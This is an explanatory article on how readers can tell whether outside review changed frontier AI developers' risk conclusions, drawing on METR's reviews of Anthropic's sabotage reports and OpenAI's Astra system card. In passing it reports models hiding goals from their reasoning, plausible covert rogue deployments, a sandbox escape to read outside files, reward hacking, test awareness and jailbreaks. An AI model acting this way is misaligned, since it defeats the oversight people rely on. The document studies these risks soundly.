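# How to tell whether external review changed a frontier AI developer's risk conclusion

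## How external review of a risk conclusion works

In an external review of a risk conclusion, people outside an AI company examine the company's own finding about how dangerous its models are, such as "risk is very low" or "the model has not reached the threshold". Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked outside experts to examine such conclusions or the tests behind them. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They may disregard the reviews, so a reader outside the company cannot assume that a review changed anything, whether the conclusion, the argument for it, or the model. To find out, the reader needs to know how a developer reaches a risk conclusion and where in that process a reviewer comes in.

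### From safety framework to published report

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model can qualify as Critical by, for example, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

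Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible reason.

Staff then test the model against these thresholds, but the results seldom settle whether it has crossed one. OpenAI describes its threshold findings as holistic judgements informed by test results. In February, Anthropic (2026) found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". These judgements make up much of what an outside reviewer can dispute.

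At Anthropic, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report, the document in which a developer argues for its risk conclusion. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The section presents eight numbered claims in support of its conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment of risk.

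Colleagues at Anthropic check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, along with the internal comments and any outside comments available by then. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have an oversight role. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's added risk small. Anthropic then publishes the report with confidential material removed.

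OpenAI follows much the same sequence under different names. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads it and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether the question needs deeper research. If it has, the group also judges a second document on the safeguards. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI publishes results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes its tests and safeguards.

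### Where the reviewer comes in, and who may ignore the review

Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report despite an outside objection. The policy requires a full external review if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that a public reader could not judge the conclusion, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. In either case, Anthropic must obtain the review and cooperate with it, but does not have to follow the advice.

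Timing also limits what a required review can change. Anthropic commits to sending the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and to asking for public comments within 30 days. Since the board and the trust ordinarily receive the report after the two officers have approved it, a required review could finish weeks after the decision. It could then still affect a revised edition or the next report, but not the original approval. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust consider the report. It also usually seeks less formal outside feedback while it is still drafting the report.

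OpenAI's commitment is looser because its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, also makes this request optional. The group considers any outside opinion as one part of the evidence and can discount it, and an executive can reject the group's recommendation.

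Reviewers have no authority over the developer, so their influence comes from publicity. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged that risk reports make a developer more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. A published review gives readers a second opinion. Anthropic says it wants reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its employees, and it calls the practice an experiment.

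### Four kinds of outside work

A few organisations do most external review. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and wrote most of the reviews that have a detailed public record. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. SecureBio specialises in biological risk and measures how much models know that would help someone make a pathogen. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models. People often call all of this work "external review", but what reviewers receive from developers and what they give back vary a great deal.

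In a review of test methods, outsiders examine how the developer measured a danger. METR did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had trained the model towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. METR received an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on an earlier model. Its 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had limited the scope to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose this format because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to run these worst-case experiments.

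Some external reviewers test the model itself. OpenAI has given testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safety measures, and has let several testers read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Testers use their own methods to assess a particular ability, then report what they find. SecureBio, for example, has a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI has also had biologists try their own scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice. The developer then decides how much weight to give the findings in its overall risk conclusion.

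A review of a written risk report examines the developer's argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted draft, a draft of its internal team's review, and answers to written questions. METR also interviewed one employee. It published a claim-by-claim assessment, recommendations, and an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such reviews can also use much less material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August 2026 report.

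In the 2025 review METR graded its objections by what they would do to the report's key conclusion:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. METR put in this class its complaint that a model's weakness to jailbreaks, prompts that get round its safety training, reveals almost nothing about its reliability on complex tasks.
- A significant issue brings real uncertainty to a claim or part of a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might have learned to keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning altogether.
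- A critical issue is severe enough that it is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR's published review contains no critical issues, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low. The issue grades reflect how the reviewer expects each issue to affect the conclusion, not how the developer responded. When a reviewer has raised only minor and significant issues, the reviewer would have predicted an unchanged conclusion, so that outcome is weak evidence that the developer dismissed the review.

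The most extensive form of external review is an independent assessment inside the company, in which outsiders reach their own risk conclusion. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report. Such an assessment need not start from a developer's draft, so any influence it had would have to appear in what the companies did afterwards.

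These kinds of review can overlap. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) as part of a wider assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data for that assessment. Access terms differ between engagements and affect how much each review can establish.

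### The levels at which a review can act

A developer's response to an objection can range from changing a sentence to postponing a release. In an invented example, a developer's draft rates as "very low" the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon. The draft also concludes that the model has not reached the relevant threshold, because untrained volunteers did no better on a written test about laboratory work with the model's help than without it.

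| Level | The reviewer's objection | The developer's change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The model cannot help novices" goes further than one test allows. | The sentence becomes "the model did not help novices in our test". |
| Evidence or argument | A written test is a poor guide to work at the bench. | The developer runs a laboratory trial, adds the results, and keeps its rating and its threshold finding. |
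| Stated confidence or rating | The trial had too few volunteers to support "very low". | The rating becomes "low". |
| Threshold finding | With the model's help, some volunteers completed the steps that usually stop a novice. | The developer finds that the model has reached the threshold. |
| Model, safeguards or release decision | The filter against dangerous requests fails in some languages. | The developer repairs the filter and postpones the release by three weeks. |

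A change at one level need not carry over to the next. The developer in the example could run the laboratory trial at great expense and keep its original rating. It could also repair the filter without changing the wording of its conclusion, even though the conclusion might now be true only because of the repair. Anyone asking whether a review mattered has to specify the level, and they still won't know what the developer would have done without the review.

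Reviewers can endorse a developer's assessment of the level of risk even when the review process changes its account of the dangers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that drafting the report and working with internal and external reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the possible dangers, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Both sets of reviewers still endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk.

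METR's reviews of Anthropic's next reports give other examples of disagreement at different levels. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This objection is to the argument, so a developer could meet it with a better argument for the same rating. In its November review of the August report, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

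A threshold finding can also change without stopping a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, cited internal evaluations and expert assessments in announcing that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient and went ahead with plans to release the model, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

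## Why the published conclusion alone cannot show what review did

Both OpenAI's own staff and outside organisations tested Astra around the time the company found that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The finding doesn't show whether OpenAI would have decided otherwise if the outsiders had never seen the model, because there is no conclusion reached without them to compare it with.

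### The missing half of the comparison

Write Y(1) for the conclusion that a developer reaches with a review. Write Y(0) for the conclusion that the same developer would have reached about the same model without one. The effect of the review is the difference between them:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(0), the counterfactual, is what the developer would have concluded if it had not sent its report to reviewers. Once the developer has sent it, nobody can observe Y(0).

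A developer could publish the same rating whether review raised its conclusion, lowered it or left it unchanged. Suppose it publishes "low" on a scale where "very low" is 1, "low" is 2 and "moderate" is 3. If it would have published "very low" without the review, the effect of the review is +1. If it would have published "low" anyway, the effect is zero. If it would have published "moderate", the effect is −1.

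The reader has to repeat this comparison at each level, from the wording to the safeguards.

Medical researchers face the same problem and address it by giving a drug to a random half of a large group, then comparing the average results of the two halves. This is hard to do with risk reports because frontier developers publish few of them and choose which ones to send out for review, so reviewed and unreviewed reports may differ in other ways. A developer could choose at random which reports get a review, but at two reports a year it would learn very little for a long time.

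### System cards that give only the outcome

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five outside organisations that tested the model: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, and the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan. In its own threshold findings, OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also prints the outside results, including unflattering ones, but rarely explains what they changed.

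Irregular had Astra attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical, and OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra write working exploits against a browser and an operating-system kernel. A reader can infer that the lack of a successful attack on a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests did not stop OpenAI from rating Astra Critical, but can't tell whether Irregular's other results made OpenAI more willing to do so.

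OpenAI justifies its finding that Astra is not Critical in biology by citing four of its own tests, on all of which the model scored below the company's thresholds. SecureBio had tested a version of Astra without the usual refusals on evading biological screening. That version gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks, although SecureBio's experts were unsure that the method would work in practice. OpenAI does not mention this result in its stated reasons for the rating. The omission does not show whether the result affected the decision, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have discussed it at length.

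The UK AI Security Institute planned to monitor the model by reading summaries of its reasoning, but it reported that up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated hacking runs. OpenAI published this finding without saying whether it had fixed the fault before release.

OpenAI does give reasons for other changes in the same card. It retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model could guess the number of right answers from the name of a software variable. It also added protections after its own automated attackers found new jailbreaks. OpenAI says a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped it define its biological threat models and expand the list of safeguards it might use for future models. It doesn't identify which threats or safeguards it would have missed without the workshop.

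Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one outside contribution in a single sentence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research, and added that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Readers learn that METR's results did not contradict Anthropic's finding, but they cannot tell from this phrase whether the testing was thorough enough to have overturned the finding or too brief to do so.

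Anthropic lists hacking tests of Claude Opus 5 by the UK AI Security Institute alongside five of its own. It draws a single conclusion from all of them, that the model is more capable than Opus 4.8 and less capable than Mythos 5. Because Anthropic gives no separate conclusion from its internal tests, readers cannot tell whether the institute's tests changed the result.

The card for Mythos 5.1 includes slightly more detail. An outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". The partner evidently contributed a fact to the card, but we don't know how severe the partner thought the incident was or whether it affected Anthropic's view of the model.

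Google has disclosed less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and receives their analyses and raw data, and its own staff then rate the severity of the harms and write the reports. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in the newsletter thezvi that Google had not named the organisations that tested Gemini 3. Without those names, readers can't ask the testers what they found.

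### How little an unchanged conclusion reveals

A reader may learn something from a developer that never changes its risk conclusions after external review, but this evidence builds up slowly, as a worked example shows.

Suppose a developer is either responsive, meaning it always changes its conclusion when a reviewer finds a serious flaw in its report, or unresponsive, meaning it never does. Suppose also that 20% of reports have a serious flaw and reviewers find half of these flaws, so they find one in 10% of reports. The reader initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be either type.

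The developer then publishes its conclusion unchanged. An unresponsive developer would do so every time, and a responsive one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer is responsive becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

After five unchanged conclusions in a row, 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, replaces 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.59 / 1.59, or about 37%. The reader would need 28 unchanged conclusions to bring it below 5%. At two reports a year, that would take 14 years.

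The next table varies one assumption, the share of serious flaws that reviewers find, and keeps the rest.

| Share of serious flaws found | Probability of responsiveness after one unchanged conclusion | After five | Unchanged conclusions needed to go below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 146 |
| 50% | 47% | 37% | 28 |
| 100% | 44% | 25% | 14 |

Even reviewers who never miss a serious flaw leave the reader at 25% after five reports, because four in five reports have no serious flaw to find. The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently across reports. A developer that reuses its arguments may repeat the same undetected flaw, which would make five unchanged conclusions weaker evidence than the table suggests.

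Knowing what the reviewer found helps much more. If the reviewer reported a serious flaw and the conclusion stayed the same, the probability that the developer is responsive drops to zero. If the reviewer found no serious flaw, the probability stays at 50%, since both types of developer would have left the conclusion alone. The 47% figure averages these two cases for a reader who doesn't know which one occurred. METR listed no critical issues in its published 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, so on the example's assumptions, Anthropic's unchanged conclusion is no evidence for or against its responsiveness.

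### Six rival explanations

Review can matter without changing a developer's published conclusion, and the conclusion can change for reasons other than review.

**Anticipation effects.** A developer that expects outsiders to read its report may repair the weak parts beforehand. Write Y(E) for the conclusion of a developer that expects a review but has not yet received any comments, and let Y(0) now stand for the conclusion of a developer that expects no review at all. The total effect then has two parts:

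Y(1) − Y(0) = [Y(E) − Y(0)] + [Y(1) − Y(E)]

The first bracketed term is the anticipation effect, and the second is the response to the reviewer's comments. For example, a team might change its rating from "very low" to "low" the week before its draft goes out, because it doubts that reviewers would accept "very low". If the reviewers then agree with "low", the record would show no change from review, even though anticipating it moved the rating a full step. Anticipation can also make a report worse, for instance by leading the team to make its claims too vague for any reviewer to refute.

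**Friendly reviewers.** Developers usually choose who examines their work. If they choose people who miss most flaws or hesitate to report them, the top row of the table applies, and even five unchanged conclusions mean almost nothing. It is hard to prove that a developer chose reviewers for that reason. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour during an episode in the institute's testing. Anthropic may have been avoiding a tester that had found problems, or it may still have been reviewing the security of its outside tests, some of which it had paused. Limits on who could use the model don't explain the difference, since the institute could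 test Mythos 5 even though that model was restricted to selected US organisations.

**Suppression of unfavourable reviews.** Suppose a report is weak and each of three independent reviewers has a 70% chance of objecting to it. A developer that commits to one reviewer in advance will get an endorsement 30% of the time. A developer that commissions all three and publishes only a favourable review will get an endorsement to publish about 66% of the time, because the chance that all three object is only 34% (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). To interpret the endorsement, a reader needs to know how many reviews the developer commissioned and whether the reviewers were free to publish. METR (2026), for example, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

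Anthropic's internal reviewers work at the same time as outside reviewers and look for many of the same faults. When both groups find the same flaw, the developer would have corrected it without the outsiders, so the outside objection made no difference even though it was right. The two groups may also influence each other. METR received a draft of the internal team's review along with Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, and could have taken points from that draft. Bowman and colleagues credited the revised account of the dangers jointly to the drafting of the report and to its internal and external reviewers, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Employees may also find it easier to win an argument with management when they can point out that outsiders will notice the same problem.

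A developer's risk conclusion may change during a review because of new models, tests or events rather than because of the reviewers. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour far more closely than it monitored earlier models. In the system card, it attributes its tighter internal controls not to outside testers but to the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved severely while working on difficult hacking problems, and to its own judgement soon afterwards that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Similarly, Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 cover different models, so a new rating in the later report need not be a response to METR's criticism of the earlier one.

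Suppose that, in the worked example, 5% of conclusions change for reasons unrelated to review. A responsive developer then changes its conclusion 14.5% of the time and an unresponsive one 5% of the time. A single change now raises the probability that the developer is responsive from 50% to only 74%, rather than to 100% as it would if conclusions changed only because of review.

Some results fall so far below a threshold that no plausible criticism would overturn the conclusion. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict how mutations affect a human protein, as a rough indicator of Critical ability in biology. It set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. Even if a reviewer had proved that both scores were 0.10 too low, Astra would still have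 been below both thresholds.

An argument about where the threshold belongs could have had more effect on the finding. OpenAI concedes that setting these thresholds is difficult, and it partly relied on a survey of 14 outside experts. The experts answered before there was a conclusion to review, and their answers may have affected the finding more than any later test of the model.

In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic put the model "well below" its engineers at AI research, so METR's agreement was unsurprising. Anthropic called whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That finding was closer, so a capable reviewer had much more room to change it, and an account of what outsiders said about it would be more useful to a reader.

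### What researchers have learned from measuring lobbying

Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with the same problem for decades, because they can see what a government decided but not what it would have decided without the lobbyists. They mostly use three methods, which would have the same strengths and weaknesses if applied to external review.

The simplest way for researchers to measure influence on a decision is to ask lobbyists, officials and observers who had it. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to the members who pay them, and sometimes reason to play it down to avoid a backlash. Officials like to appear independent. Observers tend to credit whoever was most visible. Developers and reviewers have similar incentives. A developer looks more trustworthy if it credits its critics with improvements, and a reviewer needs to show funders that its work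 matters.

Researchers can instead measure how close the outcome came to what a group wanted, a method known as preference attainment. If the government first proposed a tax of 40, a charity wanted 80 and parliament settled on 60, the outcome moved halfway towards the charity's position. But the charity may have been lucky, or a more powerful ally may have wanted the same thing. The charity may also have asked for 80 when it wanted 60. If researchers count only movement in the outcome, a group that successfully defends the existing law gets no credit.

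Comparing a reviewer's opinion with the published conclusion most clearly fails to show the review's influence when the two sides agree from the start. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR's opinion would have matched the published conclusion even if nobody at Anthropic had read the review.

The remaining method is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs the decision step by step from drafts, minutes, letters and interviews. It can separate influence from luck because it examines how the outcome came about. However, it requires documents that governments and companies tend to keep private, and it can miss an unrecorded phone call. If officials anticipated a reaction and dropped an option before anyone discussed it, that choice may also leave no trace. When events form a neat sequence, researchers can mistake an earlier step for the cause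 of the next.

### Four tests for evidence of influence

Process tracing has rules for judging how much a piece of evidence proves. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, adapted from earlier work by the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

In an invented case, a developer's draft rates a model's biological risk as "very low", and the published report rates it as "low". The hypothesis is that an outside reviewer's comments caused the change.

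- **Straw in the wind.** Passing makes the hypothesis slightly more plausible and failing makes it slightly less so, but neither settles anything. The published report, for example, uses the phrase "troubleshooting help", which also occurs in the review and does not occur in the draft. The developer may have taken it from the reviewer, but many people in the field use it.
- **Hoop test.** The hypothesis has to pass to stay in contention, but passing does not confirm it. The comments must have reached the developer before it changed the rating. If the developer changed the rating on 3 March and the comments arrived on 10 March, the hypothesis is false. If they arrived on 1 March, it survives, along with its rivals.
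- **Smoking gun.** Passing strongly supports the hypothesis, while failing does not refute it. Minutes show that a committee approved "very low" on Monday and reopened the decision on Thursday because the reviewer had found that a key trial had too few volunteers. If no such minutes turn up, the reader has learned little, because committees don't record everything and companies seldom publish what they record.
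- **Doubly decisive test.** Passing confirms the hypothesis and eliminates its rivals, and failing eliminates the hypothesis. The developer finishes its internal review, stops all testing and lodges its intended rating with an independent party. Only then does it open the outside comments. It allows no other new information to reach the people who decide until they have fixed the final rating. If that rating differs from the one it lodged, the comments are the only plausible cause. If the two are the same, the comments did not change the rating.

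The doubly decisive example still doesn't account for anticipation, because the developer knew that comments were coming when it lodged its rating. The evaluation-methods site BetterEvaluation also cautions that evaluators rarely have evidence this strong. Researchers can sometimes compensate by combining weaker tests. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes has mostly weak clues that a racehorse killed a man, but rules out the two other suspects. Similarly, the borrowed phrase would be much stronger evidence of external review's influence if a reader could show that internal reviewers had approved "very low" and that no new test results had come in. However, elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and an outsider seldom knows everyone who commented on a draft.

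The same evidence can also serve as a different test depending on what the reader already knows. A common phrase in both documents is a straw in the wind. If the published report repeats an arithmetic error made by the reviewer, copying is almost the only explanation, so the error is a smoking gun, at least for the origin of that passage.

By these standards, the unchanged conclusion in the worked example is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that the developer was unresponsive, because a responsive developer would leave its conclusion unchanged 90% of the time and an unresponsive one would always do so.

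The Astra system card provides a real case for trying the tests. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the evidence that Astra often recognises a test. Apollo had made a similar point in its contribution to the card. It did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had tested the model for only three days and Astra showed in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting that it suspected a test.

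The hypothesis that Apollo prompted the edit passes a hoop test if Apollo's comment was in the card from the start. It appears to have been, because the change log lists no later addition to that part. The resemblance between the two passages is straw-in-the-wind evidence, since OpenAI's staff or any reader of the card could have raised the same point. The change log records what OpenAI edited and when, but not who asked for the edit. A clause naming that person or organisation would have provided smoking-gun evidence.

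## Comparing the report before and after review

A reader could learn much more by comparing the draft a developer sent to a reviewer, the reviewer's comments, and the final text than by reading a change log. The draft shows what the developer was prepared to conclude before it received the comments.

### How the comparison works

The reader lists every difference between the draft and the final report and every objection in the review, then tries to match them. An objection may have no matching change because the developer disagreed, ran out of time or answered the reviewer in private. A change with no matching objection probably came from someone else or from new evidence.

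Suppose a draft rates a model's biological risk as "very low". The reviewer objects that a trial had too few volunteers, that the developer never defines "novice", and that nobody tested the model in Chinese. In the final report, the developer defines "novice", admits that the trial was small and adds a section on chemical weapons, but keeps the rating. Two of the three objections match a change, but the chemical weapons section doesn't correspond to any of them.

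The reader then checks whether the reviewer's comments came before the changes, and whether anyone else could have asked for those changes. Finally, the reader grades each change by what it affected, from the wording up to the model and its release. Without grades, a long list of small repairs can look like a large effect. In the example, the reviewer may have improved the wording and the argument, but the rating did not change.

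In the notation used earlier, the draft approximates Y(E), the conclusion before any comments, and the final report gives Y(1). The difference between them includes the effect of the developer's response to the comments and of anything else that happened in the meantime. It excludes any effect of anticipating review, because that would already be in the draft.

Developers seldom publish their drafts, so METR has used a substitute, the two-version review, in which it publishes one review of the report as first received and another of the revised report. Readers can compare METR's two lists of objections even when they can't compare the two versions of the report. But an objection can be missing from the second list because the developer rewrote a passage or gave METR new information, or because METR reconsidered.

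### The 2025 pilot report: why subtraction misleads

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covers sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR published only one review of it, so the main evidence of change is a footnote, where METR writes that an earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

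Subtraction suggests that Anthropic resolved 8 minor and 3 significant issues, or 11 of the original 23. However, METR adds that some of the issues in the published version were new. If n of the 12 remaining issues were new, only 12 − n of the original 23 survived, so

issues removed = 23 − (12 − n) = 11 + n

If METR had added four issues, for example, it would have removed 15. METR doesn't disclose how many it added, so a reader can infer only that it removed more than 11 of the original issues, assuming it didn't merge or split any.

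The breakdown by severity is no more reliable. If METR downgrades an objection from significant to minor, the significant count falls and the minor count rises, even though the objection remains. The counts also omit objections that METR never put in its review. METR says Anthropic addressed some points that METR had raised in conversation or in other written messages.

METR says the published report addresses many of the issues it had raised, so Anthropic revised the report and didn't just persuade METR to drop its objections. But METR did not publish its earlier review, so readers can't tell what most of the removed objections were, or whether Anthropic answered them with new evidence, better arguments or more cautious wording.

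METR attributes one edit to its own recommendation. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had redacted. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that allows for better algorithms, but it did not publish the figures. Anthropic also revised parts of the report after METR's questions led it to correct an answer about how it had trained the models' written reasoning.

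None of this shows whether the risk rating changed. Bowman and colleagues concluded in the published report that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", but METR does not say what rating Anthropic gave in the draft that METR received on 20 August. A few of METR's staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts, and comparing the August draft with the final report would miss any changes those comments prompted.

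### Claude Opus 4.6: the argument changed and the rating did not

METR left a much fuller record of its work on Anthropic's next sabotage report. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company published the report on 10 February 2026. METR's official review began the next day, when Anthropic shared an unredacted version. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March.

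METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of the report. A second METR review with the same title covers the 3 March version.

Anthropic had publicly committed to a rating of "very low but not negligible" before METR's official review began. This is close to the arrangement described earlier, in which a developer lodges its rating with an independent party before opening the comments. The rating was the same on 3 March, so METR's comments did not change it unless some other influence cancelled out their effect. Expecting a review could still have affected the original rating. Anthropic announced in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that some outside reviewers would see the unredacted text, so its staff knew a review was coming.

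METR's objections did change between its two reviews. The first lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the second lists 6 and 9. METR added no new issues, so the difference is the number it removed, and it printed the text of each removed objection. METR also rated 15 of Anthropic's claims on the presentation of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. It changed its ratings for only one of them in the second review.

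#### One significant issue, from objection to removal

The ratings changed for the first of the four claims in Anthropic's case. Anthropic claimed that any model it trained with its current methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations.

Companies train such models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

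In the passage that METR disputed, Anthropic focused on reinforcement learning. It first considered tasks that might directly reward a model for seeking power, and argued that its own tasks were too narrow to do this significantly. As a check, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 100 for this risk. No task scored above 18, although the check failed to run on a small minority.

Anthropic then discussed reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that the developer did not intend. A model that learns to cheat in this way might misbehave more broadly. Anthropic called this the main way it could foresee dangerous goals emerging in the near future. It listed its precautions, including tools that alert researchers when a task's instructions and its rewards don't match.

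METR objected that a model could also acquire bad goals in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, so even a convincing case about reinforcement learning would provide little assurance about the finished model. METR graded this objection as significant, rated the reasoning behind the claim accordingly, and said it "mostly" agreed with the claim.

In its review of the 3 March version, METR removed the objection, rated the reasoning "sufficient" and said that it agreed. Anthropic received the draft review six days before it sent the revised report, so METR could have caused the change. METR also states that Anthropic revised the report in response to their correspondence and the draft review. Reviewers have an interest in appearing influential, but Anthropic read METR's text before publication and could have disputed this account. METR's statement is therefore fairly strong evidence that its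 comments led to revisions, but weaker evidence that they changed this passage. Anthropic's internal reviewers were also examining the report and may have raised the same point.

METR does not describe what Anthropic wrote in place of the old argument. Anthropic may have added evidence about the earlier stages of training, or only acknowledged that they could be a source of danger. METR quotes the claim in identical words in both reviews, so Anthropic appears to have changed only the support for it, which is a change of argument on the scale of levels.

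#### What METR removed and what it kept

The other significant issue that METR removed concerned the abilities that sabotage requires. METR had wanted Anthropic to state them more clearly, ideally as claims that a test could refute. In the overview of its second review, METR still criticizes a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could perform. This complaint is slightly different because it concerns what the model can do rather than what a saboteur would need. But a reader who saw only the list of removed issues might think that METR was satisfied on both points.

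Three of the six minor issues that METR removed were only requests for clearer reasoning. For example, Anthropic had written that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data, and METR replied that Anthropic had not explained why. Anthropic had also claimed that people would notice a large outbreak of harmful messages spreading between copies of the model, and that an outbreak they missed would not be catastrophic. METR asked it to separate the two claims. A developer can meet objections like these without new research.

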